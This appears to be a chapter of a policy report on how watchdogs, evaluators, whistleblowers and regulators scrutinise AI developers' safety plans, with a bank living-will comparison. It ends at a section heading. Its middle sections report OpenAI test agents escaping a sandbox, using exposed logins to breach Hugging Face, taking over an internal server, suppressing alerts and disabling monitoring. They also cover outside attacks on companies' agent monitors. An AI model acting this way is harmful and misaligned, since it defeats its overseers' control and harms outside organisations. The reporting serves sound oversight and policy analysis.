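Only politicians can respond to a bad rating by changing the law, and they sometimes take up watchdogs' complaints directly. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published its first report on the model's safety weeks later. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, organized the letter. Google said that it was keeping its commitments. The letter received press coverage but did not lead to a law, and the signatories had no power to make Google publish anything.

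A campaign against OpenAI's restructuring had more success. OpenAI had planned to free its business from the control of the nonprofit that founded it. Former staff, academics and charities objected in open letters to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval OpenAI needed. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The letters would probably have had less effect if nobody had been able to block the deal.

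Political pressure does not always favor safety, however. Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This worry was realistic after the company's fight with the Pentagon. A firm deciding whether to adopt a stricter plan has to consider the politicians who will dislike it as well as those who will approve.

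The industry also spends heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. The group says it wants one national policy instead of differing state laws.

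Anthropic took the other side in February 2026 and gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The money helps politicians who agree with the watchdogs, but it also makes those politicians partly dependent on a company the watchdogs are supposed to criticize. US tax law bans watchdogs that are charities from campaigning for or against candidates themselves.

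### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and a company in a lawsuit can send one to people outside the case. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its move away from being a nonprofit.

One of OpenAI's subpoenas went to Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel, Nathan Calvin, later disputed the company's reading of its own safety plan. Encode had three full-time employees and was campaigning for SB 53. Calvin wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena at dinnertime, and that OpenAI wanted private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI staff. He accused the company of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

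Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the lawsuit by filing a brief supporting Musk's side. OpenAI wanted to know why Encode had done so and who was paying for it. Kwon said such subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask Encode about Musk, but that does not explain why it needed messages about a state safety bill. Its case for subpoenaing the Midas Project was weaker, since the group had not filed a brief. Tyler Johnston, who runs the group, said OpenAI had asked for its communications with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the restructuring. He said that if the company had simply asked whether Musk was funding the group, he would gladly have answered no. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't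 seem great".

A large company can treat a subpoena as routine, but a nonprofit with three employees has to find a lawyer and stop other work. Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the subpoena. If that is right, OpenAI made publishing anything riskier for the group, whether or not it meant to.

These two groups carried on regardless, and four months after Calvin's post both were criticizing OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The episode also brought OpenAI a lot of bad publicity. But if another group saw this and chose to criticize a different company, or nobody, there would be no record of it.

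### What raters need from the firms they rate

Raters rely on developers for much of their evidence. A company that refuses to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey loses only a few points but withholds information the institute can't get elsewhere. The company therefore has more leverage than the rater.

METR depends on developers even more, because it tests models and sometimes needs access that the public does not have. It does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could stop inviting it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators embedded in the company without waiting for its competitors to do the same. That would give outsiders a much better view, but Anthropic could still end their access.

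No public evidence shows that a rater has softened a grade to keep a company cooperative. Such leniency would be very hard to detect, since a slightly generous C looks the same as a deserved one. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch partly avoid the problem by scoring public documents, which a company cannot withhold in retaliation.

### Who pays the watchdogs?

This work has few sources of funding. The Future of Life Institute is the one rich watchdog, because Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was an important early donor to the institute, but it still gave xAI an F.

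The largest donor to AI safety work is probably Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety plan, co-founded Open Philanthropy.

Critics in the technology industry and the Trump administration argue that a handful of rich people have paid for what looks like a broad movement. This is largely true as a description of the funding. Groups that share a donor may also share the donor's view of which dangers matter, and they could be reluctant to criticize a company in which that donor has invested. Some critics add that strict rules would help Anthropic by burdening its smaller competitors. That argument fits SB 53 poorly, because the law's main requirements don't apply to smaller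 companies.

The usual reply to concerns about critics' funding is that somebody has to pay for this work, and most people who understand AI well enough to do so made their money in technology. Taking money from the developers would be worse. Readers can also check much of the work without trusting anyone's motives. For example, the Midas Project's case against OpenAI rested on the company's own documents, so it would be just as strong if Musk had paid for it.

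This answer works well for a claim about what a document contains, but less well for a letter grade, which depends on the graders' judgment. It also doesn't address the choice of targets. A donor who never asks watchdogs to change what they write can still decide which ones exist, and a group with three employees can investigate only a few things a year.

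## What can outsiders not learn from published plans?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose model was behind the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to check whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI realized that the attack had probably come from its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability.

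A reader of OpenAI's safety plan could not have known that the company's test environment leaked, and for about a week OpenAI did not know about the attack either. Companies deliberately leave some facts out of their published documents, and an employee or an evaluator with private access can sometimes supply them. Other facts are missing because the company has not noticed them, so no disclosure rule can make it publish them.

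### A test that escaped

OpenAI described the incident in a technical report in August. Its models were working as agents on a test that required them to find and exploit software flaws. They ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, but they could fetch software from an internal server. From 8 July, agents exploited a flaw in that server to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to their test, found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and used them to get in. By 13 July they had copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

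A research prototype did most of this. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, and the company never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, played a smaller part.

OpenAI had two months of warnings:

| Date | What happened inside OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents begin leaving each other notes on the internal server |
| Late May | A team sees an agent using this message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
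| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, and they decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After the server crashes, staff find that agents had taken administrator control of it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume, with some of the flaws fixed |
| 8 July | Agents get online again |

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was true of OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public. An alert about separate hacking aimed at OpenAI itself set off OpenAI's investigation on 19 July. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection, though Hugging Face had also independently found the address of an OpenAI server.

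### Why nobody had to report it

Neither of the Preparedness Framework's rules for unreleased models clearly covered this test. The safeguards for large-scale internal use do not fit a prototype that few people used, and those for development applied only if the models were Critical, which is disputed. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for released models. It believes those safeguards would have flagged the attack. A reader could not have learned from the plan that many of these tests shared one login to the same server, or how staff would respond to an alert.

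SB 53 did not fill the gap, because it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). According to Pho, the state did not consider the incident reportable, although the agents forged administrator credentials, which is arguably a kind of deception, and the act covers deception in some cases.

OpenAI disclosed its role anyway, a day after making the connection. It deserves some credit, but Hugging Face was already investigating, so silence would have been risky. If the victim had been less alert, a company could legally have kept such an attack secret.

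A federal proposal, the AI Kill Switch bill, had a similar gap. It would require developers to report loss of control, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement, so its drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but apparently not agents taking over OpenAI's own server in late June, which was the clearest warning OpenAI had. Constantin reports that OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout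 development.

Some people suspected that OpenAI had a commercial motive for asking California for more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems. Kimura said the proposal would push costs onto smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established ones. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom that young companies often cannot absorb such costs.

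This objection is weaker for SB 53 than for most laws, because the heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue. California has not adopted the rules, but if it did and kept that threshold, the cost would fall mainly on OpenAI's large rivals. OpenAI could still gain, since it had already begun paying for this kind of monitoring and some of those rivals might not have. Kimura thought the rules could both help OpenAI and be necessary, which seems right.

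### What the documents leave out

SB 53 lets companies redact sensitive text, but a summary can also leave out a lot without any redactions. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement matched the central estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close that estimate was to 2.

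Outsiders learn even less about models that a company has not released. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Outsiders found out about OpenAI's prototype only because it had attacked another company. Anthropic was more open. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's August report revealed it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. This disclosure appeared in a report that Anthropic had promised to publish regularly, not in a system card.

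Outsiders also mostly can't see the risks from a company's internal use of its models because, as O'Melveny explains, the assessments go to the state. Raters never see these assessments, so they can grade only what the plan promises.

A description of a safeguard does not show that it works. METR has twice tried to defeat the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had attacked OpenAI's systems and also found new vulnerabilities. An outsider who checked only whether these companies had monitoring would have missed these vulnerabilities.

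Sometimes the company itself is wrong about its safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, highlights an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and discovering it changed the company's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If a rater had asked during those eleven months whether the safeguard was working, Anthropic could have given a wrong answer in good faith.

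### Outsiders with inside access

An independent evaluator can review some of this material without publishing it. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

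METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmarks:

| What METR measured or judged | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
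| The same, including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brings almost as much measured progress as two years did before. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up, but was very unsure.

METR also checked Anthropic's public statements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By METR's calculation, one of the main indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The August report therefore understated the acceleration,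 even if its wording was technically defensible.

Anthropic announced five days later that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It had already warned investors that this might be imminent, so METR's publication did not prompt the change by itself. But METR had been inside the company until 29 October, and its questions may well have influenced the decision. No group working only from public documents could have made this criticism, which depended on the private version of the report.

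Readers cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so other experts might have read it differently. News coverage left out most of these caveats. AP (2026) summed up the finding as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

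These terms were still better than METR's previous ones. Anthropic could veto publication of another review of the August report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto can still influence a review, but METR does not seem to have been lenient with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had written that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR found that a survey of how staff used the models provided little information about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse.

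Abdullahi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR's researchers nearly the same access as an employee in October 2026, which raised questions about their independence. People who work alongside a company's staff for months may start to see things its way. METR is at least not short of money, since it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

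Companies choose whether to let evaluators in, which is the bigger weakness. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its trial risk assessments, but not xAI, which the raters put last among the big American developers. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says that even for a joint report on four of these partners, each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR published.

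### Can staff fill the gap?

Employees can see the redacted text, internal models and ignored alerts that outsiders cannot see without an invitation. SB 53 bans developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

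The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while fixing a server may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards that critics had wanted.

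California Legislature's *SB 53* also gives no protection for going to a journalist, a watchdog or an outside evaluator. It exempts whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law, which helps protect the people who make them but means that a warning can reach the Attorney General without the public ever hearing of it. Whistleblowing under the act therefore does little for the groups that rate and track the plans.

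OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public on 1 October 2026, shows how uncertain an insider's position is. OpenAI first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), but did not say what the information was.

The researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni gave their side in a letter eight days later. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed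 sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers could have broken a real rule about confidential information while trying to make AI safer, and OpenAI could have enforced that rule more strictly because the disclosures were unwelcome. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI says it has to protect the information that would settle the matter.

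SB 53 would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, since METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement inside the company. If they are right, the damage extends beyond whistleblowing to outside evaluations, because staff who are unsure what they may say will tell evaluators less. Even an evaluator with private access depends on staff to explain the data and mention what it hasn't thought to ask about.

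### Which secrets are worth keeping?

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. If METR had published the weaknesses it found in OpenAI's monitoring before OpenAI could fix them, attackers could have exploited them. Detailed results from biological tests might help someone make a weapon. Sharing secrets privately is also risky. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

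Security often justifies delaying disclosure, but much less often justifies withholding information permanently. OpenAI told the maker of the flawed server software what its agents had found and worked with the maker on fixes. About five weeks after first disclosing its role, OpenAI published a technical report with dates, methods and the warnings it had missed. The report disclosed far more than SB 53 requires or a watchdog could have pieced together.

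Several other kinds of fact look fairly safe to publish, and there is already a precedent for each:

| Fact | Main risk of publishing it | Precedent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable model exists inside the company | Rivals learn roughly how far ahead it is | Anthropic's August report |
| A safeguard failed, and for how long | Small once the company has repaired it | Anthropic's classifier gap |
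| Agents escaped a test, and staff missed warnings | Small once the company has fixed the flaws | OpenAI's technical report |
| An estimate of how fast AI is speeding up research, with its range | Rivals learn the pace, but not how to match it | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The risk of embarrassment is larger in every row, and a company that publishes such facts when its competitors don't will look careless by comparison. This is a good argument for requiring all companies to publish them.

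Redactions made to protect trade secrets are harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic says it redacted evidence that could speed up other developers. This is partly a safety argument, because if racing makes AI more dangerous, so does helping rivals race. But a company that cared only about its lead would give the same reason, and a company could also use it to hide embarrassing evidence. METR saw what Anthropic removed and says it has described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. When a company redacts documents it publishes under SB 53, however, the company itself describes what it removed, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check that description against the original.

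## What does a regulator add when there are only a few firms?

American regulators can read the confidential parts of the plans that the biggest banks write for their own failure, and they can reject a plan they don't find credible. No American agency has these powers over an AI developer's safety plan. The European Union has had something close to them since August 2026. California's Attorney General, who lacks them, used older laws to investigate and then sue OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

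The bank plans, known as living wills, are probably the best precedent for regulator review of AI plans. In them, a few famous firms each describe how they would handle a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The regulators got banks to move money and simplify their structures, which is more than raters have clearly achieved with AI developers. But the regulators took almost four years to formally reject a plan, and nobody knows whether the improved plans would work.

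### How a regulator rejects a living will

During the financial crisis of 2008, governments rescued large banks because they feared what would happen if the banks collapsed. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by requiring each large bank to explain how it could go through bankruptcy in a "rapid and orderly" way. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, review the plans together. The process can escalate through five steps:

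1. The bank submits a plan with a public section and a much longer confidential one.
2. If both agencies find the plan "not credible", or think it would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, they tell the bank what is wrong with it.
3. The bank submits a corrected plan by a deadline.
4. If the plan still falls short, the agencies can make the bank hold more capital or cash, or restrict its growth and activities.
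5. If the bank has not fixed the problems two years later, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

This covers all three jobs of a reviewer, and the later steps would cost a bank far more than a bad headline.

### The verdicts of 2016

The largest banks filed their first plans in July 2012. Two years later the FDIC found eleven plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join that finding, so the banks did not face the legal consequences of a joint rejection. Both agencies told the banks to improve their plans.

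The first joint rejections came in April 2016, when the agencies ruled on the eight most important American banks:

| Bank | Federal Reserve | FDIC |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo | Not credible | Not credible |
| Goldman Sachs | Weaknesses, but not rejected | Not credible |
| Morgan Stanley | Not credible | Weaknesses, but not rejected |
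| Citigroup | Weaknesses, but not rejected | Weaknesses, but not rejected |

The five banks whose plans both agencies had rejected had until 1 October to fix them. The regulators said that JPMorgan, for example, had no adequate way to estimate how much cash each of its important subsidiaries would need in a crisis, or to make sure the cash would be there. A reader could not have worked that out from the public section of the bank's plan.

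JPMorgan set up a company within the group to hold money for its subsidiaries, and signed an agreement that commits it to support them in a crisis. Bank of America made a similar arrangement. Both banks had to back their plans with assets, whereas many of the food companies that Oxfam rated improved their policies without changing much else.

In December 2016 the agencies accepted four of the five corrected plans. They rejected Wells Fargo's again because the bank had not done enough to simplify its legal structure or to show that shared services, such as computer systems, would keep running if part of the group failed. The agencies barred it from setting up new international banking entities and from acquiring any nonbank subsidiary. They also threatened to cap the size of its nonbank and broker-dealer businesses if it missed a second deadline in March 2017. Wells Fargo fixed the plan, and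 the agencies lifted the restrictions in April.

Wells Fargo responded quickly for a very large company, but it had other reasons to please its regulators. It was also in the middle of a scandal over accounts its staff had opened without customers' permission.

### What the public could read

The public sections are much less impressive. Under the rules, a bank must name its main subsidiaries, business lines, foreign operations and senior officers, summarize its finances, and outline its strategy for bankruptcy. Most of this was already in banks' annual reports. The confidential sections contain the facts that determine whether a plan would work, such as how much money each subsidiary would need and which contracts might end.

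The regulators were also secretive about their standards. In April 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the regulators publish the framework they used to assess the plans. When the regulators released their verdicts that month, they also published an explanation of the framework and their letters to the banks. The public learned far more about the quality of the plans from these letters than from the banks' own summaries.

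A regulator can therefore make a plan more informative without publishing all of it. Similarly, if an AI safety plan had redacted test results, an official who had read the full version could publish a verdict and the main reasons for it. This would give raters better evidence than they have now.

The living wills also show that review, like every other kind of scrutiny, cannot establish whether a plan will work in a crisis. None of the eight banks has failed since 2016, so their plans remain untested. When Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank of global importance, collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a sale to its rival UBS instead of carrying out the resolution plan they had prepared. In June 2024, after twelve years of review, the American agencies still found weaknesses in how four of the eight largest banks planned to wind down their derivatives, contracts whose value depends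 on other assets.

### One press release, 210 inspections

Publicity can make a regulator more effective. The best evidence is *Regulation by Shaming* (Matthew Johnson, 2020), a study of American workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces where its inspectors had found serious violations. Its offices generally issued one if the proposed penalty reached a cutoff, $40,000 in most of the country.

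A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably not much more dangerous than one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first was likely to get a press release. Matthew Johnson used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the inspection. He compared other workplaces in the same sector and within five kilometers of a workplace just above the cutoff with those near one just below it.

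After an OSHA press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at neighboring workplaces, which also had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The evidence suggests that employers mainly worried about how their workers would react.

The evidence on OSHA's press releases is much better than any on AI companies, but publicity would probably multiply a regulator's effect less for AI companies. OSHA can inspect only a small share of American workplaces each year, so a press release is valuable because it influences thousands of employers that OSHA won't visit. With five to eight AI developers, a regulator could inspect them all. On the other hand, AI developers depend heavily on a few skilled staff, and an official finding would give those staff stronger grounds for complaint than a C grade from a nonprofit.

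A regulator also needs findings before it can issue a press release. OSHA publicized what its own inspectors had found, as British Columbia did when it listed mills that had broken their permits.

### Who can review AI plans now?

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. It is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. It can require a developer to comply with the rules or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, which had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $12 billion, compared with $1 million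 for a violation of SB 53.

Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice also have to give the AI Office their full, unredacted safety plan and a report on each of their most capable models. Meta refused to sign, but the EU's AI Act still applies to it. European rules also cover more models and more kinds of harm than any current American state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

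The act's main gap is that it does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that this exempts the kind of test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was already on sale.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, but it also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office, help pay for it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The office will publish a yearly report and can write further rules. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later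 ones. But the act does not seem to let the office reject a plan for being too weak.

An early version of New York's bill required outside audits. CSIS reports that the requirement met fierce opposition and was dropped before the governor signed the bill, much as the audit requirement in California's bill was. Illinois's law requires outside review.

Federal review is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test models before release. In September 2026 several developers also promised the White House they would strengthen their internal oversight and submit to independent audits. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes this accord as nonbinding. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said companies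 would have to make the commitments "more specific".

Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may have to start work before they know which standards to apply.

| Reviewer | What it can see | What it can judge | What it can order |
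|---|---|---|---|
| Bank regulators | The full plan and the bank's internal records | Whether the plan is credible | A new plan, then limits on the business, then sales |
| EU AI Office | The full plan, internal documents and the model | Whether the developer follows the act, and whether the model poses a serious risk | Fixes, restrictions or withdrawal, with large fines |
| New York's new office | The plan, incident reports and registration details | Developers' practices, in a yearly report | More reporting, through new rules |
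| Auditors under the White House accord | Whatever the company agrees to show them | Whatever the company hires them to judge | Nothing |
| California's Attorney General | What a subpoena produces | Whether it thinks a company broke the law | Nothing directly, but it can ask a court |

### Can a company choose its own auditor?

An auditor with full access could do two of a reviewer's three jobs, but a company might choose an auditor who is easy to please.

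Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and remeasured some of the pollution to check their work.

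Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favorable report.

Gujarat's auditors measured smoke, so a false report was easy to expose. An auditor who overrates an AI safety plan would be harder to catch, because the auditor often has to judge whether a safeguard is good enough. That makes it more important that someone other than the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Nothing announced so far about the White House accord suggests that it will work this way.

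### California takes OpenAI to court

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. At the end of that month, his office subpoenaed OpenAI to learn more about the security of its models and the risks they posed. The office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026).

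OpenAI had been disclosing a good deal without a regulator. Duball reports that by 30 September the company had sent notices to 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models. Some of the models had got past an organization's security controls, and some may have disrupted an online service.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI had recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", a number that no rater or tracker had found.

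The figure is an allegation, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness. An agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website is much less alarming than hundreds of agents attacking another company. But raters would want this kind of information, and the public learned of the figure because someone with legal power had asked.

Even so, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta told reporters that dozens of other incidents remained unexplained (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

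A company can spend months disputing how many documents a subpoena requires it to hand over. Bank regulators have less of this trouble because they supervise banks continuously, so a bank that stonewalls them still has to deal with the same people afterward.

OpenAI denies that it has been uncooperative. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes its reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

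OpenAI has a point about being singled out. Four days before the state's suit, several nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving agents from more than one company, including a false report to the police in Philadelphia. But other developers' failures would not excuse OpenAI's, and they don't explain why it would hold back details from the state.

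### Why isn't this an SB 53 case?

California's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page, but neither that page nor the opening summary mentions SB 53. The most likely reason is that SB 53 counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt, so it fits the attack poorly.

The older laws are broader. California's unfair competition law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. A practice can be unlawful because it breaks another statute, so the state might still argue that a violation of SB 53 was part of the unfair competition. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 prohibits if those policies include its published plan.

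The state can also treat OpenAI's public promises about safety as evidence of deception. A published plan could therefore have legal consequences even where SB 53 does not apply, and so could what a company openly discloses about its safety problems. Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

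The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted only 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts can also count each person a company misled as a separate violation, and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so the penalty could be far larger.

The court orders matter more than the money. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If Bonta wins, a court could impose binding changes of a kind that SB 53 doesn't provide for. But those changes would come long after the attack and apply to only one company, and a judge with little background in AI might have to decide what counts as a safe test environment.

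Other states have also used general consumer law. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that on 14 October eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. State officials can evidently act without an AI law, but they have to wait until something looks like a violation. A reviewer could object to a bad plan before the company relies on it.

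### A small industry is cheap to inspect

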